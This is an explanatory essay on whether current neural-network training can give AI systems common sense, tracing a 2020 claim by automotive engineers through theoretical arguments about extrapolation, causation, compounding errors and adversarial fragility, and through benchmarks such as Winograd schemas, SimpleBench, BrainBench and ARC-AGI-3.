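# Can artificial general intelligence research give neural networks common sense, and how soon?

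## The question, where it came from and the terms it uses

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units. Developers train it rather than write its rules by hand. They adjust the strengths of its connections, using large amounts of data, until it does a task well. Neural networks write text, transcribe speech and pick out pedestrians in images from car cameras. Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that nearly all people share, and the ability to apply it in unfamiliar situations. Researchers have been trying to give computers common sense since the 1950s. Many see this as part of the search for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can learn and do the full range of tasks people can.

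In February 2020, three car industry engineers, one at the supplier Valeo and two at Volkswagen, called it "questionable" whether the principles behind the AI of the time could simulate common sense (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*). A DNN is a deep neural network, one with many layers of units, and HAD is highly automated driving. The engineers wrote that research towards this goal fell under artificial general intelligence (AGI) and often took the human brain as its model, and they expected little success in the short term. They used this five-sentence passage to explain why they did not pursue the subject further.

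### The claim of 2020

The engineers were concerned with perception, the part of a driverless car's software that uses cameras and other sensors to work out what is around the car. They wanted a way to argue that a neural network doing this job was safe enough. The draft industry standard of the time was little help because it covered machine learning only in cars with a human driver ready to take over.

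Sämann and colleagues began by dividing the causes of a neural network's weaknesses into inherited and acquired, much like nature and nurture. Inherited causes are the principles by which the technology works. Acquired causes are the things developers choose and can therefore improve: the data, the driving conditions they design for, the layout of the network, the training process and any processing of the output. Sämann and colleagues decided to "accept" the inherited causes, including the lack of common sense.

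They never list the principles, but they count the network's layout among the acquired causes, reasoning that all layouts share the same principles. Setting aside data, layout and the details of training leaves the basic method of adjusting connection strengths step by step to reduce a measured error. On that reading, the doubt is bold, because a network with a new layout and a thousand times more data would still run on the old principles. If such a network had common sense, the doubt would be wrong, whether or not anyone had learned anything from the brain.

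The engineers describe in steps how a weakness leads to an accident. Suppose a network learned to detect pedestrians from images in which almost nobody wore a costume. It may then do badly on people in costume. This is an insufficiency, a latent weakness that nobody notices as long as everyone dresses normally. On a carnival day, a child in a dinosaur suit steps off the kerb, and the image of that child is the triggering input. The network does not detect the child, which is an error, a measurable mistake by the network. If the car then drives on towards the child, the whole system has behaved wrongly, and the engineers call this a failure.

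Not every error leads to a failure. If the child had been walking along the far pavement, the same mistake would have made no difference, and a second sensor might have caught it in either case. Failures can also be mild. The engineers give the example of needless braking, which could happen if a network mistook a poster of a person for a real person.

Sämann and colleagues identified five kinds of insufficiency. A network lacks generalization when its accuracy drops on data unlike its training data. It lacks robustness when disturbances in the input, such as dirt or a squashed insect on the lens, make it perform worse. It lacks explainability when nobody can rigorously establish which features of an image led to its answer. It lacks plausibility when it produces physically absurd outputs, such as a pedestrian of impossible size, or gives wrong answers with high confidence. It lacks efficiency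 when it needs more time, memory or computation than the car's hardware can provide.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it processes in use, and it usually arises without anyone intending it. New car models, unusual weather and a camera mounted at a different angle all produce one, and the engineers expected a network trained on European-looking cities to lose accuracy in Asia. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker, or a tester acting as one, has deliberately altered slightly so that the network misreads it. Stickers on an object or on the camera lens can be enough.

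The engineers wrote only that common sense would be useful for a "fundamental improvement", not how it would help with each of these problems. The link is clearest for plausibility, since anyone who knows how big people are, and that they do not float, would reject many absurd detections. It is also fairly clear for generalization, since a person who has never seen a dinosaur suit can still tell from the trainers sticking out at the bottom that someone is wearing it. The link is much less obvious for adversarial stickers. Common sense could even make efficiency worse, if a network that knows more about the world also has to be bigger.

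### What the claim rested on

The passage cites two works, neither of which is about common sense. The engineers cited Eth's *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) for the statement that AGI research often builds on the brain. Eth compares the safety of three routes to AGI, one of which does not start from the brain. The comparison shows that brain-based routes exist, but Eth does not count how many researchers follow them or argue whether they would lead to common sense.

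The low expectations for the short term came from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey conducted in May and June 2016 of 352 researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences. The main question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the combined forecast gave even odds of this within 45 years. But this would take far more than common sense. A sensible ten-year-old has common sense but can't do every job better than the adults who do it for a living. If doing every task requires common sense, the forecast gives a latest date for common sense but very little information about the earliest one.

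The two sources use "general intelligence" in slightly different senses. Eth meant AI at least as smart as humans in most or all facets of intelligence, and did not mention cost. Later definitions vary more. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) required the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposed measuring it with the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) compared this definition with several others. OpenAI's definition refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while the researcher François Chollet's is based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues concluded that there is no consensus and that the term should be dropped, partly because they do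 not think human intelligence is general either.

Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on the definition. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that they are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The paper tested this claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and only definitions based on task performance supported it. One person did all the scoring, so the exercise is more an illustration of a real problem than a measurement. We can't infer from an announcement that AGI has arrived, or a forecast that it is decades off, whether a network has common sense, such as knowing that a child often follows a ball into the road.

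### How a network is trained

The doubt of 2020 concerns the principles of the technology. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the researchers who developed the method, explain it with a network that sorts pictures into houses, cars, people and pets. Developers first collect a large set of images and label each one. They feed an image to the network, which returns a score for every category. Before training, the scores are useless. A formula called the objective function expresses the gap between the actual scores and the desired ones as a single number, the error.

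Next comes the step that does the work. Each connection has a strength, or weight, and LeCun and colleagues compare the weights to knobs. For every knob the training algorithm computes how much the error would rise or fall if the knob went up by a tiny amount. The list of all these numbers is the gradient. The algorithm then turns every knob slightly in the direction that lowers the error. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes

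$$w - \eta \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

where *E* is the error, the fraction is that weight's entry in the gradient, and *η* is a small step size. The algorithm repeats this on one small batch of images after another until the average error stops falling. A typical network in 2015 could have hundreds of millions of weights.

The network learns what a person looks like without anyone programming in a description. Units in the first layer typically come to respond to edges, those in the next layer to arrangements of edges, and those in later layers to parts of objects, because responding that way lowered the error. The dispute is mostly about whether training to lower the error could also produce knowledge of what people *do*.

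After training, developers score the network on a test set of images it was not trained on. A good score shows that the network did more than memorize, but not that it can handle a distribution shift. Developers commonly make the test set by holding back part of the original collection, so if the training images include no dinosaur suits, the test images are unlikely to include many.

The method has grown since 2015, but its core is the same. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how developers now build the large models behind chatbots. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which desirable outputs earn a reward and undesirable ones a penalty. The training signal then comes from these rewards and penalties, but training still adjusts weights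 in small steps to improve a measured score, so learning by reward also belongs among the current principles.

Bengio and colleagues also note that the units of any neural network are loosely modelled on the neurons of the brain. The label "brain-inspired" therefore distinguishes one approach from another only if it means that a system takes its structure, learning rule or training signal from findings about biological brains.

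### What counts as common sense

Suppose a ball rolls into the street from between two parked cars. A network that labels it as a ball, with the right size and position, has made no error. A human driver who sees the same ball eases off the accelerator, because a child may be running after it, even though no child is visible in the image. Inferring what may come next is a different ability from recognizing the ball.

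The first well-known definition of common sense for machines would handle this case by deduction. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed an "advice taker", a program that would reason with sentences in a formal language. He wrote that a program had common sense if it deduced for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what people told it and what it already knew. If someone tells the advice taker that a child follows every ball and then shows it a ball, it concludes that a child is coming. But the premise is false, because many balls roll into the road with nobody behind them, and a driver who slows down has not proved that a child is coming.

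Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that common sense needs knowledge of time, space, physical interactions and people, and that it almost always involves plausible reasoning, which reaches conclusions that are sensible but may be wrong. One of their examples is the question of whether sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Hardly anyone has a stored fact about pins and carrots, so the answer has to come from broader knowledge of sharp and soft things, and they found that nobody had a general method for deciding how broad that knowledge should be. Another example is a cleaning robot that meets a cat and should not run it over, sweep it up or put it away on a shelf. Each situation like these is rare, but there are endlessly many of them, which is why Davis and Marcus doubted that adding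 facts one by one would get a machine very far.

*Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2022) defines common sense as "the ability to make effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" in pursuit of practical goals. Brachman and Levesque argue that much of daily life is routine, and that people turn first to common sense when something unusual breaks the routine. Driverless cars are one of their main examples of machines that lack common sense. Even a vast stock of facts combined with good inference would not be enough by their standard. A program that correctly answers "might a child follow that ball?" and then drives on at full speed does not have common sense.

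The disagreement affects what counts as evidence. A written test of everyday reasoning comes close to what McCarthy asked for, and it can cover much of what Davis and Marcus describe. But it can't show that a system will use the right piece of knowledge, unprompted, at the moment it's needed.

Recognizing and inferring are less separate than the ball example suggests. Davis and Marcus discuss a photograph of a kitchen in which the top of a chair shows behind a table. That patch of the image would be hard to identify on its own, but viewers know what it is because it matches a chair on the near side. They also know that there is a table under the tablecloth, although no part of it is visible. If ordinary seeing depends this much on background knowledge, common sense could prevent some perception errors directly, as well as helping a car respond sensibly to what it has seen correctly.

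### Three questions in one

The 2020 judgment combines claims, some of which could prove true and others false. One is about the principles, namely whether adjusting weights to reduce a measured error, with enough data and with rewards where useful, can produce common sense. Nothing in that question requires AGI under any definition.

Another question is whether brain-inspired systems are better than ordinary neural networks at everyday reasoning. Sämann and colleagues mentioned the brain as the usual model for AGI research, but gave no reason to think that copying it would or wouldn't help.

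The engineers' practical interest was in a third question, whether success would reduce perception failures soon. Success on the other two questions would not guarantee this. A model that reasons well about balls and children may be too large or too slow for a car's computer, and knowledge of the world cannot remove an insect from a lens. The engineers did not say how many years they meant by the short term, but almost seven had passed by December 2026, enough to check the prediction against what researchers have built.

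## Theoretical arguments about what learning from data can achieve

Sämann and colleagues doubted that current learning principles could produce common sense, but they gave no argument for this. Other researchers have given arguments, some with mathematical proofs. A sound proof that training can't produce common sense would make most testing pointless, so the assumptions behind each argument about the network, the data and the goal are very important.

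### Learning outside the training data

The oldest of the arguments rests on a 1997 experiment with networks that are tiny by today's standards. Marcus retold it in *Deep Learning* in 2018. He had trained three-layer networks to copy binary numbers. All the training numbers were even, so the last digit was always 0. The networks learned to copy these and also copied some even numbers outside the training set, but they got every odd number wrong. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network returned 14 (1110). Adding units or layers made no difference.

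The rule for adjusting weights explains why. For a weight that leads from input digit *i* to unit *j*, the entry in the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ij}} = x_i\,\delta_j$$

where *x* is the value of the digit and *δ* is how much the error would change if unit *j* received slightly more input. The last digit was 0 in every training example, so this product was 0 every time and training never touched the weights leading from that digit. Meanwhile the last output unit got the same correction in every example, which was to stay off. What the network learned about copying the other digits did not carry over, because each output digit has weights of its own.

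Designers can make several connections share one weight. Convolution, a standard technique in image recognition, does this so that a network can recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture. Marcus accepts that this works, but only for recognizing the same thing in different positions.

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, applied the lesson to common sense. Anyone knows that if you break a bottle of liquid, some of the liquid will probably escape, and this holds for bottles of any size and for drinks nobody has invented yet. If common sense consists largely of such open-ended rules, and a trained network is reliable only near its examples, then training alone will not produce it. Marcus proposed a hybrid that combines learning with the methods of ordinary computer programs, in which a variable *x* can stand for any number and an instruction to copy *x* works even on numbers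 nobody has tried.

But the four training examples that Marcus printed in 2020 (0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100) fit two rules equally well. One is "copy every digit" and the other is "copy the first three digits and write 0". People pick the first because of what they bring to the puzzle, since nothing in the examples favours it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) makes the point generally: for any finite range of training data, infinitely many processes agree inside the range and disagree by any amount outside it. One of its illustrations compares the sine wave with a polynomial:

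$$x - \frac{x^3}{6} + \frac{x^5}{120} - \frac{x^7}{5040} + \frac{x^9}{362880}$$

The sine and the polynomial stay within 0.01 of each other between −π and π, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 12. If the noise in the data is much larger than the gap between the curves, a learner given only data from between −π and π can't determine which curve produced it.

People face the same problem. When the data allow several solutions, they rely on assumptions that lead them to prefer one. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) calls these assumptions inductive biases. The dispute with Marcus is therefore about whether training can supply useful biases or researchers have to build them in.

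Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this with a puzzle similar to one from a 1999 study, in which Marcus and colleagues found that seven-month-olds could pick up the pattern in "la ta ta" and recognize it in new syllables. Li and Webb gave networks three arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by two different tokens, and trained them to complete the second group by the same rule. To check whether a network had learned the rule itself, they replaced the internal activity for ABA with the activity for ABB and counted how often the answer flipped to the one the other rule would give. With 200 different training examples almost no answers flipped, and with 100,000 all of them did. Plain multilayer perceptrons, the type of network in Marcus's experiment, also reached 100% when the data were varied enough.

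Another of Li and Webb's tests is more like Marcus's test with odd numbers. During training, some tokens appeared only as A and others only as B, and Li and Webb then swapped their roles. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the perceptrons did worse as more tokens were restricted to one role in training. With 10,000 tokens, they made no mistakes. But every swapped token had appeared in training in the other role, whereas Marcus's networks had never received a 1 in the last place. More variety in the other digits would not have helped those networks, because the gradient for the last digit's weights would still have been 0.

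McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for something like variables inside seven language models whose designers had not put any there. Inside such a model a sentence is a vector, a long list of numbers. If that vector were simply the sum of one vector per word, "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" would come out identical. McCoy and colleagues therefore tried an equation that ties each word to its role:

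$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here *f* is the vector for a word, *r* is the vector for its role, such as subject or verb, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. *W* and *b* reshape the result without changing its structure. When the researchers replaced a model's own vectors with vectors from this equation, the model behaved almost as before. They also edited the role of "clever" in the model's internal version of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving it from the doctor to the lawyer, and the model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

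This partly supports Marcus. Networks that handle language and logic well do seem to use something like variables, as he said they would have to, but they can learn to do so in training. They also remain unreliable in some ways. Griffiths and colleagues note that a misspelling or a change of capitalization can still alter a language model's behaviour, and that these models learn from trillions of words, where a person needs perhaps 10 million to 100 million. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tested networks that write short programs. One group held steady at 13.1% correct on the first attempt when the programs had to do things outside the training range, but another group's performance dropped by over 30% when the programs needed unfamiliar structures.

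Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "outside" the training data. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, compares two definitions. Balestriero and colleagues counted an input as inside only if it lay within the smallest convex shape containing all the training examples, like a rubber sheet stretched over them. When inputs have more than about 100 values, a new one almost never falls inside, so by this definition networks almost always extrapolate. Chollet drew the boundary around the thin, curved region that natural data occupy. Street photographs, for example, are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. By this definition, most of what networks do is interpolation. Freeborn thinks both descriptions are probably right, and that networks are likely to do badly outside the region of natural data.

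The 1997 experiment proves that if the data never vary in some respect, training may teach a network nothing about that respect, however many layers it has. It does not prove that a network trained on varied data cannot learn common sense. The remaining worry is about rare cases, and Marcus, in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, still calls outliers the "Achilles' Heel" of neural networks. A child in a dinosaur suit is a problem for a network whose training included pedestrians only in ordinary clothes, but less of a problem if the training also covered toys, fancy dress and cartoons.

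### Watching and acting

Marcus also thought that a neural network could easily learn a correlation, but that representing its cause would be harder. For example, height and vocabulary are correlated across the population because children grow taller as they learn words, though neither causes the other.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) express this kind of worry mathematically in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They build on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", whose rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. By their causal hierarchy theorem, for almost every possible arrangement of causes, even complete data from a lower rung do not settle all the questions on the rungs above. For example, perfect knowledge of which things occur together still leaves open what would happen if somebody changed one of them.

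Suppose a school sorts its pupils by height and vocabulary, and finds these proportions:

| | Small vocabulary | Large vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Tall | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Half the pupils are tall, and 80% of those (0.4 / 0.5) have a large vocabulary. If a growth treatment made every pupil tall, how many would have a large vocabulary?

In one possible school, height affects vocabulary because only tall children can reach the shelf with the good books. After the treatment everyone can reach it, and 80% end up with a large vocabulary. In another school the hidden cause is age. The older half are all tall and 80% of them have a large vocabulary, while the younger half are all short and only 20% do. Both schools produce exactly the same table, but in the second the treatment changes nobody's age, so the share with a large vocabulary stays at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%. Treating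 a few pupils would show which answer is right, but data on a million more untreated pupils from the same school would not.

Experiments aren't enough for questions on the top rung either, which are about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose that in a trial, 50% of patients recover with a drug and 50% recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and harm the other half. The results fit both possibilities, so they can't show whether a particular patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. Whether a crash would have happened if the car had braked earlier is the same type of question.

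The theorem matters in practice for driverless cars, because recordings of human drivers are data from the bottom rung. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying people and can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from the light, but it will then fail to brake for a pedestrian, because the light is off until someone brakes.

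Neural networks can learn from more than passive observation. Reinforcement learning lets a system act and record the results, which provides data from the middle rung, intervention. Written text also contains countless reports of people trying things, from medical trials to failed recipes. A network trained to predict such text still learns only by observation, but its data includes reports of experiments. The theorem does not rule out learning about causes from these reports, though it does not guarantee that a network will draw correct conclusions from them.

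*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a system that makes good decisions after enough different changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model of those surroundings. The proof infers probabilities from the system's decisions, much as one could from a person's bets. When two changes are mixed in varying proportions, the proportion at which the system switches from one decision to another reveals a probability that it is acting on. Enough of these probabilities yield an approximate causal model. The result assumes that the system has information about what has changed, which may not be true of a self-driving car in sudden fog.

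*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to systems that pursue goals over many steps. The method offers the system a choice between two goals, such as getting an outcome at most *k* times in *n* attempts or getting it more often than that. The system's first move shows which goal it is pursuing, and therefore roughly what probability of the outcome its choices imply. The error in the recovered probabilities shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of *n*, so quadrupling the number of attempts roughly halves it. The proof assumes a finite number of situations that the system can observe completely, and it does not cover systems that only pursue goals one step away.

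Both papers show that if training produces a system this capable, the system will have the causal knowledge, whether or not anyone designed a place for it. Neither shows that training will produce such a system. The causal hierarchy theorem still holds, and it rules out learning causal knowledge from passive recordings with no assumptions about how causes work. Current learning principles are broader than that and include learning by reward.

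### Errors that multiply

LeCun, who helped develop the training method that he, Bengio and Hinton described in 2015, has become one of the best-known critics of large language models, the method's most popular product. In a January 2026 interview with The New York Times, he argued that the industry's heavy emphasis on these models could hold back the development of genuinely intelligent systems. NYU, where he is a professor, summarized the interview in *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026).

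One of his arguments, familiar from talks he gave in 2023, is a calculation. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Let *e* be the chance that any one token takes the answer off the set of acceptable answers. If the answer can never get back, the chance that *n* tokens in a row are all right is

$$(1-e)^n$$

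With a 1% chance of error at each step (*e* = 0.01), the model succeeds 37% of the time over 100 steps, but only about once in 23,000 attempts over 1,000 steps. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

The arithmetic is right, but multiplying by the same number at each step assumes that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere. Suppose instead that the model makes no errors on 90% of tasks and goes wrong at one step in ten on the other 10%. The average error rate is still 0.01, but the success rate is 90% over both 100 and 1,000 steps. It barely changes because all the errors fall on the same 10% of tasks, and the model has already failed nearly all of those by step 100.

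The other assumption is that errors are permanent. Let the model notice and repair a mistake with probability *c* at each later step. In the long run the share of time it spends on track settles at

$$\frac{c}{c+e}$$

With *e* = 0.01 and a modest *c* = 0.1, that is 91%, however long the task is. A model that checks its own work, or runs a program and reads the error message, has some chance of correcting its mistakes. Even if it could correct none of them, a lower error rate would be enough. A model that made one error in about 9,500 steps would complete 1,000 steps without an error 90% of the time.

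So, by this calculation, language models could still succeed at long tasks if they had low error rates or a way to recover from errors, and developers can train for both. The calculation remains a strong objection where actions can't be undone, as when a car causes a collision.

LeCun's other complaint applies to answers of any length. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports an April talk in which he called current systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He said that everybody in AI was talking about systems that act, but almost none of those systems could predict the results of their actions. He wants a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. A system could then plan by trying out actions in the model before acting. He thinks such models will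 have to learn from images, video, sound and other noisy data, rather than from huge amounts of text. His start-up, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build them, so he, like his opponents, has a financial stake in whether he is right.

The 2025 theorem about agents implies that a language model that reliably achieved varied goals over many steps in some setting would have to contain a predictive model of that setting, whatever its training data looked like. People can therefore test LeCun's claim by putting systems in unfamiliar surroundings and seeing how they cope, which is the idea behind the interactive games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. A system could have a good model of how a computer program will respond to a command but a poor model of how a dropped plate will behave.

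LeCun objects to the data language models learn from and to what developers train them to predict. The video-prediction networks he proposes also learn by adjusting their weights to reduce a measured error, so even if he is right about language models, his doubt is different from the one the engineers had in 2020.

### A proof about every learning method

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that building a human-like system by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish.

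One theoretical argument involves an imaginary engineer who can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She can use any learning method ever invented. Her task is to find a program of limited size that picks suitable behaviour in new situations, and the program only has to do slightly better than chance.

The proof works by reduction, a standard technique for showing that a solution to one problem would also solve another. It starts from the problem of deciding, given samples from some source, whether a short program can predict them perfectly or no short program can beat guessing. This problem is already known to be hard. If the engineer had a fast method that always worked, she could solve it quickly by running her method on the samples and checking whether the result beat guessing. That would also give her a fast method for every problem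 in the class NP.

NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as making a timetable with no clashes. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no fast method of *finding* a solution, even for a computer that can make random choices and occasionally be wrong. The proof depends on this belief, written NP ⊄ BPP. As of December 2026, nobody had proved or refuted it. It is a weaker assumption than one about exactly how slow the best methods must be. A faster method for an NP problem would not affect the proof unless its running time grew no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

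In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) pointed out that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof requires the engineer's method to work for any source of examples, including ones constructed to be as hard as possible, but human behaviour is one particular source with a great deal of structure. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and showing that behaviour fitting the definition is among the hard cases. It would also require accounting for the inductive biases of real learning systems, which do better on some kinds of data than on others.

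Worst-case hardness is often a poor guide to practice. Blum and Rivest proved in the late 1980s that finding weights that fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in NP, even for a network of three units. Developers have trained vastly larger networks ever since, because the examples they care about are not the ones in the proof. The low bar in the engineer's task also weakens the argument, since writing is a human behaviour and language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that text is only a narrow slice of behaviour, but they would then have to explain why the rest is hard when this slice was not.

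These arguments prove that no fast method learns well from every possible source. But common sense comes from one source, the everyday world, and infants learn a good deal about it.

### Why small changes fool a network

The remaining theories concern perception. They are attempts to explain why a network that recognizes thousands of objects can misidentify one after a change that people would barely notice.

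Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that much of neural networks' vulnerability to small, deliberate changes in their input follows from simple addition. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If a unit adds them up with weights of +1 or −1, changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total will raise it by about 31. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.6. This is why a network can classify an image correctly despite random speckle but misclassify it when an attacker adds a much fainter, chosen pattern.

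Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks depend on such faint patterns because the patterns help them classify images correctly. They defined a feature as anything a network can compute from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the most damaging small change to the image. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will learn any useful feature, robust or not.

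Researchers tested whether networks can learn from real patterns that people can't see. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They took a picture of, say, a dog, altered it slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". To a person, the result looks like a dog with the wrong label. They did this for the whole training set, choosing the false labels at random, and trained a new network only on these altered pictures. That network was right on 63% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The slight alterations must have carried real information about what cats look like, even though people can't see it.

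Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that useful patterns explain only some of this fragility. He constructed alterations that fooled a network just as well but taught a new network nothing about real photographs, so some fragility comes from flaws in what the network has learned. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues still shows that the useful patterns exist, and that a network can be fragile without having learned anything false.

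This matters for common sense because the problem isn't a lack of knowledge about the world. If a network uses a faint but genuine clue to what cats look like, learning more about cats would not in itself lead it to stop using that clue. A different training objective can. In adversarial training, developers alter the training images in the worst way they can find and measure the network's error on those images. This method still adjusts weights to reduce a measured error, so it falls within current principles.

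Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, put part of the blame on size. They measure sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the network's output to the change in the input that caused it. Suppose a network fits *n* training examples, each with *d* values, more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, which means that it has memorized some of the noise. If it has *p* adjustable weights, its sensitivity is at least of the order of

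$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Intuitively, the output has to bend sharply to pass through all the noisy points, and a network with few weights can't spread those bends out.

The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, so *nd* is 153.6 million. The formula gives √15.36, or about 3.9, for a network with 10 million weights, and √1.024, or about 1.0, for one with 150 million. The smaller network has more than enough weights to fit 50,000 labels, but it would need about fifteen times as many to fit them smoothly. Because the bound leaves out a constant factor, only the comparison between the two figures is meaningful. The bound does not apply to a network that learns without memorizing noise.

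The law also gives only a minimum size for a robust network. A large network can be as fragile as a small one if its training doesn't push it towards smoothness, and experiments are needed to measure how much robustness any method gains in practice. If the theory is roughly right, though, part of the fragility that engineers saw around 2020 came from networks that were too small for their data.

By this formula, a car's network trained on a million frames from a high-definition camera, at about 6.2 million values each, would need some six trillion weights. The true figure should be far lower, since neighbouring pixels are nearly alike and a frame contains much less information than its number of values suggests. But the formula still favours bigger networks, and a car's hardware can spare only limited time, memory and computation, a limit Sämann and colleagues had already listed among their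 five kinds of insufficiency.

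## Tests that compare AI models with people on everyday reasoning and sight

None of the theoretical arguments rules out common sense in a network trained on varied data, so this section covers what trained networks can do. Every model here was trained using current learning principles. If one does a task as well as people do, those principles are enough for that task, provided the test measures the ability to do it.

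In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of sentence pairs called Winograd schemas. In one of them, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the solver has to say what "it" is. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, so the puzzle seems to require knowing that things only fit inside bigger things. By 2019, language models trained on large amounts of text and then on similar puzzles were getting more than 90% right. Davis, who had helped design the test, reviewed the results with Marcus and three others in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that those machines had common sense, because patterns in the wording could give away many of the answers.

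### Written questions

SimpleBench is a 2024 test with 213 six-option multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, a model answers every question five times, with instructions to reason step by step and pick the most realistic option, and its score is the average. Guessing would earn about 17%. The human baseline is 83.7%, based on nine people with no special training who took the same test.

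OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% on SimpleBench in 2024. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 81.9%. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* lists it as the top model, just below the nine people. The claim in that title is probably out of date. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a review page by a browser company, gives leaderboard figures from 8 September: 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro and 83.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Tabbit later marked these figures as unverified because it could not recheck the original leaderboard, but they fit the upward trend.

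In early 2026, language models still made some odd mistakes. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 questions in 20 groups of five, each group built around a mistake that these models tend to make. The best of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with extra reasoning time, got 80.3% right, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 39.7%. In one question, your boat needs repairs and you have to decide whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. The right answer is to sail, because the boat has to get there too. This question is in one of the two hardest groups, where the models averaged 40% and GPT-4o got nothing right.

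Tang's explanation is that the familiar pattern of walking short distances overrides the model's knowledge that a thing must be present for someone to repair it. That fits Brachman and Levesque's view that common sense lies in using what one knows. More reasoning raised scores by only about three points overall, and it lowered GPT-5.4's score on simple physics questions by 27 points.

The models were also unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 with extra reasoning gave the right answer on every run for only 74% of the questions. (Tang states that each model answered each question ten times, but the totals imply three.) Tang calls the questions trivially easy for people but did not test people on them, so nobody knows how far below people the models were. All eight models are older than those that matched people on SimpleBench.

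### Games without instructions

Somebody has written about most everyday situations, so it is hard to write a question that is new to a model trained on a large part of the world's text. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, uses small video games instead of written questions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, has up to five keys and an undo key, and in some games can also click on a square. Nobody explains the keys, the rules or the aim. In the game cd82, one key turns a bucket and another dips it to apply paint, and the player has to discover that the aim is to recreate a pattern in the top left corner.

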